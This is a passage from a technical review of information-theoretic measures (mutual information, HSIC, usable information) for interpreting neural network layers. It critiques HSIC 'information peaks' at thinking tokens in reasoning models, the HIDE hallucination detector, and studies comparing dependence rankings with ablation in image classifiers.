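where V is the average squared distance of the scaled activations from their class mean. As the classes tighten, the irrelevant information must eventually fall. The choice of noise matters a great deal, though: if V is 0.01, the limit is 0.5 nats with σ = 0.1 and 50 nats with σ = 0.01.

They tested this on a four-layer network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Before estimating, they compressed the images and the activations to four dimensions each, a method from *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023). Their estimate of the irrelevant information fell late in training, and it fell sooner with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

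As a check, Sakamoto and Sato repeated the measurement with the version of normalised HSIC that Ma and colleagues used, and the score followed the same pattern. This supports the geometric account more than the informational one, because for a deterministic layer and a continuous input, the score grows without limit as the constant ε in its formula approaches 0. Its changes during training are visible only because ε is positive (they used 0.00001).

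*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoids the problem by studying networks whose hidden neurons are either on or off. A layer of ten such neurons has at most 1,024 states, so its information about the input is finite and can actually fall. The layers had to be narrow because 10,000 test images are enough for only about ten binary neurons.

Across 375 trained networks, compression was common, and in most experiments the information about the input ended at least 25 per cent below its peak. But compression was not consistently related to accuracy. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between this information and accuracy was −0.76 for one architecture and 0.78 for another. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can compress by discarding either irrelevant details or what the task requires.

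### Measuring parts of a layer

A single neuron usually does not determine the output, so its mutual information with the output can vary. Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar contrast between whole layers and single neurons when they measured information about the input in an image classifier. With only two bins per neuron, nearly every image had its own pattern across a layer, so the information in whole layers stayed close to 9.21 nats, the maximum for 10,000 images, throughout training. But the information in most individual third-layer neurons fell as training went on.

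The scores of the parts do not add up to a score for the layer. Two units that determine refusal only in combination can each score 0, while a hundred copies of one unit can all get the same high score even though together they are no more informative than one. The scores also depend on how we divide the layer. Let A and B be independent units that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output be A. The two units have 1 bit and 0 bits of information about the output. We can describe the same layer by A + B and A − B without losing any information, but each coordinate then has 0.5 bits. Individual scores are therefore most useful when we have another reason to treat the neurons as the natural parts, such as an activation function that acts on each one separately.

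### Adding noise

Adding noise makes a whole-layer score finite by hiding small differences between activations. The score then measures how well the layer separates inputs at the scale of the noise, so it is meaningless unless the researcher reports that scale. For a single normally distributed activation with standard deviation 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1, the score is 3.3 bits. If we multiply the activation by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network computes the same outputs, but with the same noise the score doubles to 6.6 bits. Scaling the noise to the size of the activations, as Sakamoto and Sato do, removes this particular problem.

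Saxe and colleagues objected that noise added only for the analysis is arbitrary, because the network doesn't operate with it. Goldfeld and colleagues responded by training the network with the noise in place. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images. Networks trained with noise made 51 errors at a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. Small amounts of noise also left the activations similar to those of the noiseless network.

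Building the noise into the network also means that the data-processing inequality still applies, because each noisy layer is computed from the previous noisy layer. If one instead adds fresh noise to each layer of a finished network, a later layer can score higher than an earlier one just because it spreads the same inputs further apart.

The method takes a lot of computation. For the small tanh network, Goldfeld and colleagues' theory required 4 billion samples to keep the error below about 0.8 nats, but they used 4 million after checking that more did not change the results. In general, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method is infeasible for a language model's layers.

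### Limiting the reader

Mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the plain text, but it is of no use to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They therefore fix a family 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the *usable information*, or 𝒱-information, as

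$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T)$$

The first term is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve without T as an input, and the second is the lowest with T. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information. With linear predictors and normal errors of fixed variance, the difference is the share of variance explained, R², times the variance of Y.

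Usable information can grow from layer to layer. In the two-layer example, a linear probe gets 0 bits of usable information about refusal from X and the full 0.918 bits from X². Squaring X adds no information, but it puts the existing information in a form that a linear probe can use.

The output's entropy minus a probe's loss is an estimate of usable information, which can distinguish layers. It is also a lower bound on mutual information, but that bound is uninformative here because we already know the mutual information between a layer and the model's own output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) records usable information for this reason, noting that raw mutual information "cannot order deterministic layers". Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that for suitably limited families of predictors with bounded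 losses, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples.

The result depends on the chosen family of probes, and researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. With a simple probe, a good score is more likely to reflect the representation than the probe itself, but a simple probe can miss information that a larger one would find. To measure how much this matters in nine image classifiers, Spiridonov and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from its output, and scored them by R² on new images. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the linear decoder's score fell from about 1 in the first to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the classifiers.

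Larger decoders recovered more where a layer had far fewer outputs than inputs, so the scores depended on the decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues also scored layers with random weights, and comparisons between trained and random layers were more stable than the scores. The linear decoder and the largest one agreed on which layer preserved more in 18 of 20 cases.

A probe's score should also be compared with that of an equally flexible probe trained on a baseline input. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) gives an example from a model that generates human movement by gradually removing noise. A linear probe on the last layer predicted the balance of the final movement more accurately than a direct calculation from the model's current estimate of that movement. This result alone doesn't show that the layer contains information missing from the estimate,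 because the probe was trained and the calculation was not. A fair test would check whether a probe on the layer outperforms an equally flexible probe trained on the estimate, or whether adding the layer to the estimate improves the prediction.

*Conditional probing* (2021) turns this into a general method that trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the layer together, then reports the improvement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains why this can change conclusions about language models. Comparing separate probes on the word embeddings and on a deeper layer penalizes the deeper layer for discarding word identity, even if it has added information about context. Conditional probing showed that deeper layers add more than the separate comparison had suggested.

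For a language model, the least arbitrary choice of reader is the model's own unembedding, the final step that converts activations into scores for each possible next token. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) applies the unembedding at every layer without any training and compares the result with a linear probe. A gap between them means the layer contains linearly readable information about the next token that the unembedding does not yet express.

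Such gaps can be large early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) took activations from the language model Pythia-1B after 256 training steps and replaced the model's own unembedding with the one from step 1,000. This lowered the prediction loss by 1.50 nats per token, although the activations were the same. At step 512, the same swap lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats.

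## What have these measures been used to show about language models?

Most published uses of these measures on language models rely on HSIC, and most score one response at a time. The main result is that the scores jump at words such as "Wait" and "So" in the long working that reasoning models write before they answer. The models therefore seem to gain information about the correct answer in bursts, but the scores probably measure how similar two vectors are rather than how much information one contains about the other.

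### Information peaks in reasoning models

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, studied six open reasoning models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 100 competition mathematics problems, they recorded the last layer's representation just before each generated token. They also recorded the model's representation of the correct answer. This "golden answer" includes the written solution steps as well as the final result, according to the conference version of the paper. They then scored each token by computing HSIC between the two representations with a Gaussian kernel, as a stand-in for mutual information.

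A token counts as a peak if its score exceeds

$$Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the scores in that response. Peaks made up between 0.51 per cent of steps, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 4.8 per cent, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These shares do not show that peaks are a separate kind of step, because the rule flags the upper tail of any smooth distribution. It would flag 0.35 per cent of normally distributed scores and 4.8 per cent of exponentially distributed ones.

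Qian and colleagues applied each model's unembedding to the representations at the peaks to find out which words they correspond to. Common results were "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Okay", which they call thinking tokens. QwQ-32B's peaks more often gave "To", "the" and "we", which have little to do with reflection. Counting the words at the peaks also doesn't show whether those words are more common there than in the rest of the text.

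In all five pairs that Qian and colleagues compared, the reasoning model's average score was 1.5 to 2.6 times that of the ordinary model it was trained from, and its peaks stood out more from the other steps. Two of the pairs showed the same difference in peak height on science and medical questions. Reasoning training therefore changes something that affects the score, but what the score measures depends on how it is computed.

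### What counts as a sample?

HSIC measures the dependence between two random variables, so estimating it requires many pairs of values. A single token provides only one pair, its representation and the answer's. With n = 1, Qian and colleagues' trace formula gives 0/0. They do not define n, which could be the number of prompts or the number of coordinates in each vector.

If the samples are prompts, the score for step 200 compares the representations at that step across many problems. It is high if problems with similar representations also have similar answers. This does measure dependence, but it gives only one score for step 200 over the whole collection. It would also combine unrelated points in the responses, since the 200th token may be "Wait" in one response and an equals sign in another.

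If the samples are coordinates, the method pairs each coordinate of the token's representation with the same coordinate of the answer's. It treats these pairs as separate draws from one distribution, and every token in every response gets its own score.

The evidence suggests that the samples are the coordinates of a representation rather than prompts. Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem and look for peaks within it, which they could not do with a score that pools problems. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, followed the same implementation and used "a 512-dimensional subsample" of each representation. Subsampling would save little computation if the samples were prompts, but it saves a great deal if they are coordinates, because a kernel matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 64 times as many entries as one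 for 512.

Suppose a token's representation is (−1, 0, 1) and the answer's is (1, 0, 1). If we treat the coordinates as three samples, they are the same pairs as in the running example (Y = X²), so the Gaussian CKA at bandwidth 1 is again 0.264. There, CKA measured how a model's refusals vary with a unit over many inputs, but here it measures only how much coordinates with similar values in one vector tend to have similar values in the other. The true mutual information for a single problem is 0, because the correct answer to that problem does not vary.

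A similarity score of this kind can be high for reasons unrelated to the answer. Suppose the two vectors each have 512 coordinates with variance 1 that are unrelated across the vectors, except for one coordinate that equals 20 in both. That coordinate alone produces a linear correlation of about 0.44. Rotating both vectors in the same way also changes the score, but would not change Gaussian HSIC computed over prompts.

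The position of a word in its sentence could also explain the peaks. "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Hmm" usually open a sentence, so the representation that predicts them comes at the end of the previous one. If the answer's representation is taken from its last token, it also comes at the end of a sentence, and the two may be similar for that reason. Replacing the correct answer with the written solution to a different problem would test this. If the peaks stayed in the same places, they would not reflect information about the correct answer. Qian and colleagues do not report such a test.

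With a Gaussian kernel, the trace formula cannot give more than 1, but the average score for the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B is 4.04, so the code must compute something else. It may be the normalised version from Ma and colleagues, because that version can exceed 1 and Qian and colleagues cite them for their use of HSIC. The average for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is 0.06. If these scores measured information, the Llama model would have about 1/67 as much information about the answer as the smaller Qwen model, which is hard to believe.

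Qian and colleagues also prove two theorems that bound a model's error rate using the total mutual information between the correct answer and all the representations in the response. The theorems concern true mutual information over a distribution of problems, so they do not apply to HSIC scores within one response. The upper bound on the error rate also assumes that the model always gives the answer its representations make most probable. The prompt's representations almost always identify the problem, and therefore its correct answer, so the upper bound would be 0 for every model, even though real models make mistakes.

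### What the suppression test supports

To test whether thinking tokens matter, Qian and colleagues prevented the models from generating them by setting their probabilities to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell clearly, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. Accuracy did sometimes rise as they banned more thinking tokens. They suggest that the models used substitutes, such as "But wait" for "Wait".

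This intervention changes which words the model can write, and therefore all the text that follows. It leaves the scored representations as they were until the first banned word would have appeared. The result supports the claim that these models reason worse without certain words, but it does not show that the representations at the peaks contain special information, or that a high score identifies important representations. The random control may also be too weak. A model's vocabulary contains more than 100,000 tokens, and most of them rarely appear in a mathematics solution, so banning a few at random would change little. A fairer control would ban words that are equally common but have low scores.

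Other researchers got different results from similar bans. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned words such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and "however". For QwQ-32B, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Competition | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
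| AMC 2023 | 91.25% | 95.50% | −30% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.33% | 71.33% | −16% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | −31% |

Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so the changes on those two rows are less than one question. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks, including one where a smaller model dropped from 34.75 to 27.50 per cent. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Penalising words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "okay" caused "minimal degradation" and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each.

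The findings may be compatible because the lists of words differ. Qian and colleagues' peaks include "So", "Let", "To" and "Therefore", which Wang, Feng and colleagues did not ban. Models may need ordinary connectives to write out a solution but can often do without words that introduce a second look. In that case, only some of the words at the peaks would matter.

In the tests in the table, QwQ-32B normally wrote between 7,500 and 15,200 tokens per problem, but the responses that Qian and colleagues scored averaged between 490 and 512 tokens for every model. This suggests that they stopped recording at 512 tokens, so the peaks they found may come mostly from the early part of the reasoning.

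Qian and colleagues also passed the representation through the same layer a second time whenever the model generated a thinking token. This raised accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, including a relative gain of 20 per cent on AIME 2024 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is at most five questions. They used thinking tokens to trigger the extra pass because computing the HSIC score requires the correct answer, which is unknown when a model is in use. A comparison with extra passes at other tokens would be needed to show that the timing matters.

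### How much the peaks depend on the bandwidth

Yauw and colleagues applied the same method to three of these models, with 200 problems in each of four subjects. A single bandwidth did not work for every model, so they used 50 for the two Qwen models and a median heuristic for Llama-8B. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one peak:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
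|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 63.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-8B | 96.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

The two Qwen models come from the same family and use the same bandwidth, but one has peaks in every logic problem and the other has none. Yauw and colleagues attribute the absence of peaks to kernel saturation, and warn that the percentages are not comparable across models with different bandwidths. Even a high percentage is weak evidence of anything unusual, because a response of 512 independent, normally distributed scores would contain at least one peak 83 per cent of the time.

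They then varied the bandwidth for Qwen-7B:

| Bandwidth | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0 | 89.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| 25 | 52.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 200 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 60.5 | 88.0 |

In logic, the peaks disappear and then return as the kernel widens. The tokens at the peaks also change, from mostly punctuation and spaces at bandwidths of 25 or less to words such as "So", "Let" and "That" at 100 or more. The finding that peaks fall on thinking tokens therefore depends on a setting that mutual information does not have. Qian and colleagues chose their bandwidth by searching between 50 and 400, but do not say how they judged which value was best. The figure for code at a bandwidth of 50 also differs between the two tables (79.5 and 94.0 per cent), and Yauw and colleagues do not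 explain why.

If the samples are coordinates, the median heuristic makes the kernel's bandwidth too large for Llama-8B. Yauw and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between whole representations, which for a model with 4,096 coordinates is roughly 64 times the typical gap between two coordinates. At that bandwidth the kernel is almost linear, so the method would mostly detect linear similarity between the two vectors.

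The peaks were also hard to reproduce. Yauw and colleagues generated three responses to each mathematics problem with different random seeds, then divided the number of peak tokens common to all three by the number found in at least one. Among problems with peaks, this overlap averaged 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B. The token that recurred most often was the first one in the response. Qwen-14B, for example, began all 200 of its responses with "Okay". Overlap was not significantly related to whether the model solved the problem all three times.

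Yauw and colleagues nevertheless conclude that peaks distinguish "genuine" reasoning, which is always correct and has recurring peaks, from "lucky" answers. They also conclude that genuine reasoning has fewer peaks. Their counts cast doubt on both conclusions. For each model, the genuine and lucky groups together contain as many problems as the model solved on all three attempts, so the lucky answers were just as reliable. For Qwen-14B, 99 of the 120 lucky problems had no peak in any of the three responses, while every genuine problem had at least one. Unless the peak counts come from a separate set of responses, the genuine problems must usually have more peaks, and the paper probably reports the direction backwards.

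They also compared the peaks with a different measure of computation. A token counts as deep if the model's prediction, read out with the unembedding at each layer, settles only in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers. Depending on the model and subject, 63 to 94 per cent of peaks were deep, compared with 46 to 76 per cent of all tokens. Peaks are therefore more likely than other tokens to be deep, though deep tokens are common overall.

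### Detecting hallucinations

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, used HSIC to detect hallucinations, which are answers that are false or unsupported by the text the model was given. They reasoned that a hallucinated answer should depend less on the input, so its representations should be less related to those of the question. Their method, HIDE, works as follows:

1. Generate one answer and record the middle layer's representations for the input and the answer.
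2. Use a keyword-extraction program to choose up to 20 important tokens from the input and the same number from the answer.
3. Compute a modified HSIC between the two sets of representations.
4. Flag the answer as a hallucination if the score is below a threshold.

HIDE was tested on six models and four question-answering data sets. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a hallucinated one, so chance is 50 per cent. On average, HIDE's AUC was about 29 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best other method that needs only one answer. It was about 3 per cent higher than that of the best method that compares several answers, and HIDE took about half the computing time. Results varied by data set. For Llama-3.2-3B, HIDE's AUC was 77.6 per cent on questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) but only 58.4 per cent on trivia questions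 without one (TriviaQA). Comparing the wording of five answers gave an AUC of 79.7 per cent on TriviaQA.

These results show that the score can be useful, but they are weak evidence for the explanation. The samples here are keywords, and HSIC needs each input keyword to have a partner in the answer. HIDE chooses the two lists separately, so nothing makes the third keyword from the question correspond to the third from the answer. If the matching is random, a standard unbiased estimate of HSIC averages 0. HIDE's version changes the denominators so that it works with fewer than four keywords, and with random matching it averages

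$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\;\bar k\,\bar l$$

where n is the number of keywords in each list, k̄ is the average similarity between different keywords in the input, and l̄ is the same for the answer. When all the keywords are very similar, this is 0.25 for two keywords, 0.16 for five and 0.05 for twenty. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower, as do answers whose keywords differ more from one another, even if there is no relation between input and answer. An answer with one keyword always scores 0, so any positive threshold would flag it.

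If a model's hallucinated answers tend to be longer or more rambling than its correct ones, HIDE could detect them without measuring dependence. To help separate these explanations, one could compare HIDE with a detector that uses only the answer's length, and with HIDE scores recomputed after shuffling one list of keywords. If shuffling left the AUC unchanged, the method would not be detecting the relation between input and answer.

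### Reasoning steps, distance correlation and HGR

Other researchers measure information in the reasoning text. Ton, Taufiq and Liu, in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, estimate the information gain at each reasoning step to find where the reasoning fails, without needing people to label each step. In tests on toy arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, this identified failures more accurately than methods based only on the final answer. *Think or Not?* measures each step's contribution in a similar way, and also measures how far the reasoning departs from an ideal path. Longer chains tended to depart further and gain less information per step, especially when the final answer was wrong. If the HSIC peaks mark real gains in information, they should coincide with steps that score highly on measures like these, so comparing the two would be a useful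 check on the HSIC results.

Distance correlation is rarely used in this field, and the few published examples do not relate a language model's representations to its own output. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026) compares the layers of audio language models with recordings of people's electrical brain activity. The samples are paired by moment in time, so the pairing is meaningful, but neighbouring moments are not independent. The paper also uses the ordinary biased formula, so high scores between long vectors should be compared with a baseline that shifts or shuffles whole stretches of the recording.

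The other examples involve only behaviour, not internal representations. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses distance correlation to compare sets of ratings, because the relation between two raters' ratings may not be linear. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) uses the same measure to compare models' reasoning scores across the parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In both papers each variable is a single number, so the problems of high dimension don't arise.

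No published study appears to use HGR to relate a language model's representations to its answers. Such a study would be straightforward for single units and a yes-or-no output such as refusal, where HGR is easy to estimate and interpret. Each prompt would supply one sample, so n would clearly be the number of prompts.

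## Do dependence rankings agree with ablation and patching?

Dependence rankings partly agree with ablation and patching. In small image classifiers with ReLU units, ablating the neurons in a layer that share the most mutual information with the class usually does more damage than ablating random ones. When the ranking covers several layers at once, ablating the top-ranked neurons can do less damage than ablating random ones. In language models, most of the evidence concerns rankings based on linear relations, and the results depend heavily on how researchers change the activations.

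### Scoring the agreement

Suppose each of N units has a dependence score and a damage score, which is the accuracy the network loses when we ablate that unit. Spearman's rank correlation replaces both scores with ranks and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between unit i's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

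Rank correlation gives every unit equal weight, but researchers mostly care about the top of the list. If only 10 of 1,000 units matter, and the dependence measure puts exactly those 10 at the top while the other 990 are in random order in both rankings, the rank correlation is only about 0.03. Rank correlation can also be misleadingly high. If 500 of the units are never active, they score 0 on both measures, and the correlation is about 0.86 even when the order of the other 500 is random.

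*Top-k overlap* is the number of units that are among the k highest in both rankings. With k = 10, the overlap is all 10 units in the example with 10 important units, and averages 0.2 units in the example with 500 inactive ones. Two random rankings of N units have an average overlap of k²/N, so two random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 768 share about 13. Papers convert this count to a percentage in different ways. If two lists of 50 share 30 units, the overlap is 60 per cent of each list, or 43 per cent of the 70 units that appear on either.

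Both of these scores usually rely on ablating one unit at a time, which can change very little if other units carry the same information. *Cumulative ablation* removes progressively more units and tracks accuracy. Researchers run it with the lowest-ranked units removed first, with the highest-ranked removed first, and in random order. If the ranking reflects importance, accuracy falls more slowly than in random order when the lowest-ranked units are removed first, and faster when the highest-ranked are removed first. A curve with 20 points needs 20 evaluations of the network, however many units the network has.

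Noise in the scores also limits how well two rankings can agree. For example, damage scores from two separate sets of inputs might correlate at 0.5, and dependence scores at 0.9. Then, even if the noise-free damage and dependence scores were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation between them would be only about √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67.

### The dispute over image classifiers

The best-known negative result comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They studied a simple network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet. They scored each unit by its *class selectivity*:

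$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images.

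A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much ablating it would harm the network. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. A unit that carries a little information about every class has low selectivity, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information and got qualitatively similar results. They warned that methods for understanding networks through their most selective units might be misleading.

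Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. They studied a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that was trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Since overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by 0.06 points.

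Zhou and colleagues compared several unit scores with how much removing each unit lowered overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-affected class. One score was a unit's highest Pearson correlation, across classes, between its activation and the network's predicted probability for the class. Removing units that scored high on this or on selectivity lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more. In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points in over half of cases, and by up to 50 points.

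The worst of 365 classes would show some loss even if ablation only added noise. But if removing a unit randomly switched 2 per cent of answers between right and wrong, the worst class would lose only about 3 points of accuracy with 200 test images per class, so the larger losses are real. They show that the damage score has to use the same output variable as the dependence score. For example, if we rank units by their dependence on refusal, we should measure how ablation changes refusals rather than general performance.

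*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) later found that some units mattered for most classes, others for only a few, and some for none. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that penalised class selectivity. According to Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks*, discouraging selectivity could raise test accuracy by over 2 per cent, while encouraging it quickly made the network worse. These experiments show that a network can learn to classify well without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, because training under the penalty can produce a different solution.

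### One-bit mutual information, layer by layer

The most thorough test of a nonlinear dependence measure is in Amjad, Liu and Geiger's *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018). They used five fully connected networks. One MNIST network and one for FashionMNIST, a similar data set of clothing images, each had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A smaller FashionMNIST network had two hidden layers of 20. The two CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers, one with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons and the other with 1,000, 750, 500 and 250.

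They trained each design with ReLU units and with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They also varied the training method, using no regularisation, weight decay, dropout (which silences random neurons during training), or dropout with batch normalisation (which rescales each neuron's input using its average and spread over a batch). For each setting, they trained 50 networks (35 for CIFAR-10) from different random starting weights.

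To estimate mutual information, they reduced each activation to one bit. A ReLU neuron counted as on if its activation was above 0, and a sigmoid neuron if it was above 0.5. They computed the mutual information between this bit and the true class on images held out from training. With two bins, ten classes and MNIST's 12,000 held-out images, using frequencies in place of probabilities introduces a bias of only about 0.0004 nats, so estimation error is not a concern.

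They also ranked neurons by entropy, which ignores the class altogether, and by a version of selectivity based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\max_y\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T\mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\big)$$

T is the on-or-off bit. The formula measures how far the bit's distribution within each class departs from its overall distribution, and takes the largest value. KL selectivity can rank neurons differently from mutual information. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for exactly one class has a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits and a mutual information of 0.47 bits, while a neuron on for exactly five classes scores 1 bit on both.

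Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of both hidden layers together and set them to zero, starting with the lowest-ranked. In the MNIST network with ReLU units and weight decay, removing the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy did about as much damage as removing 101 at random. With dropout, it left accuracy 51.2 points lower than random removal did. The reported p-value is the smallest the test can give for 50 networks, so removing the low-entropy neurons must have done more damage in all 50. Removing the neurons with the least mutual information was also about as harmful as random removal with weight decay and more harmful with dropout. KL selectivity was largely unrelated to damage.

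The results changed when they ranked each layer separately. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing 80 neurons at random in a first hidden layer of 100:

| Network | Ranking | Lowest 80 removed | Highest 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | Mutual information | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, weight decay | KL selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |
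| MNIST, sigmoid, weight decay | Mutual information | +10 | −11 |

The sigmoid results in the table come from setting neurons to their average activation. When Amjad and colleagues set sigmoid neurons to zero instead, the relation was generally weak and varied with the training method. With batch normalisation, rankings made little difference for either sigmoid or ReLU units. In an MNIST network with ReLU units, removing the 80 first-layer neurons with the lowest KL selectivity was no better than removing 80 at random.

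Amjad and colleagues suggest that reducing activations to one bit may be too coarse for these networks, but their earlier tests give this explanation little support for sigmoid units. They repeated the analysis with finer bins in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), an earlier version of the paper. In a sigmoid network, these bins revealed differences between layers that one bit had missed, but the ablation curves within each layer hardly changed.

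Even with ReLU units and no batch normalisation, the rankings failed in some layers to predict which neurons were safe to remove. In the second layer of the MNIST network, the order of removal made almost no difference, probably because many neurons carried the same information. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, removing the neurons with the least mutual information was no better than removing those with the most, and random removal did less damage than either. Amjad and colleagues think these neurons are informative mainly in combination. In the first layer of the small FashionMNIST network with dropout, the ranking by KL selectivity was reversed, so the most selective neurons were the safest to remove.

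Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because separating active neurons from inactive ones is easier than ranking the active ones. In the third layer of one CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had almost no effect. Any measure can separate these two groups because the inactive neurons are always 0, and entropy does so here without using the class at all.

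One-bit scores can even make an important neuron look inactive. In the second layer of the other CIFAR-10 network, more than half the neurons had zero entropy, yet removing them lowered accuracy. These neurons were always on, so their information was in how strongly they activated, which one bit cannot record.

### Simpson's paradox

A relation that holds within every group can disappear or reverse when we pool the groups, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose three neurons in the first layer have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits of mutual information with the class, and ablating each one lowers accuracy by 4, 5 and 6 points respectively. Three neurons in the second layer have 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 bits, and ablating each one lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between mutual information and accuracy loss is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons.

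Amjad and colleagues found that neurons in later layers of their networks generally had more mutual information with the class, because they combined general features from earlier layers into class-specific ones. But removing them reduced accuracy less. In the MNIST network with dropout, removing 80 random neurons from the first layer left accuracy 28.9 points lower than removing 80 from the second.

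The collapse after 101 removals happened because most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any neuron in the second layer. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons across the whole network therefore eliminated almost all of the first layer before any of the second, which left the later neurons with almost no features to combine.

The increase from layer to layer doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which applies only to whole layers. Single neurons can each become more informative while the layer as a whole does not, if the neurons' information overlaps more.

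Amjad and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, and that researchers should not compare mutual information or selectivity across layers. The advice is sound, but pooling the layers does not fully explain the earlier results. Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each layer, and found that most of the negative relation came from within the early layers and that the later layers showed no relation. If pooling had been the only problem, these separate correlations should have been positive.

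Batch normalisation may explain part of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks unless they noted otherwise, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in networks trained with it. The two groups also ablated units differently. Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing that unit alone. No experiment has tested these explanations separately by changing one factor at a time in the same network.

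### Rankings of neurons in language models

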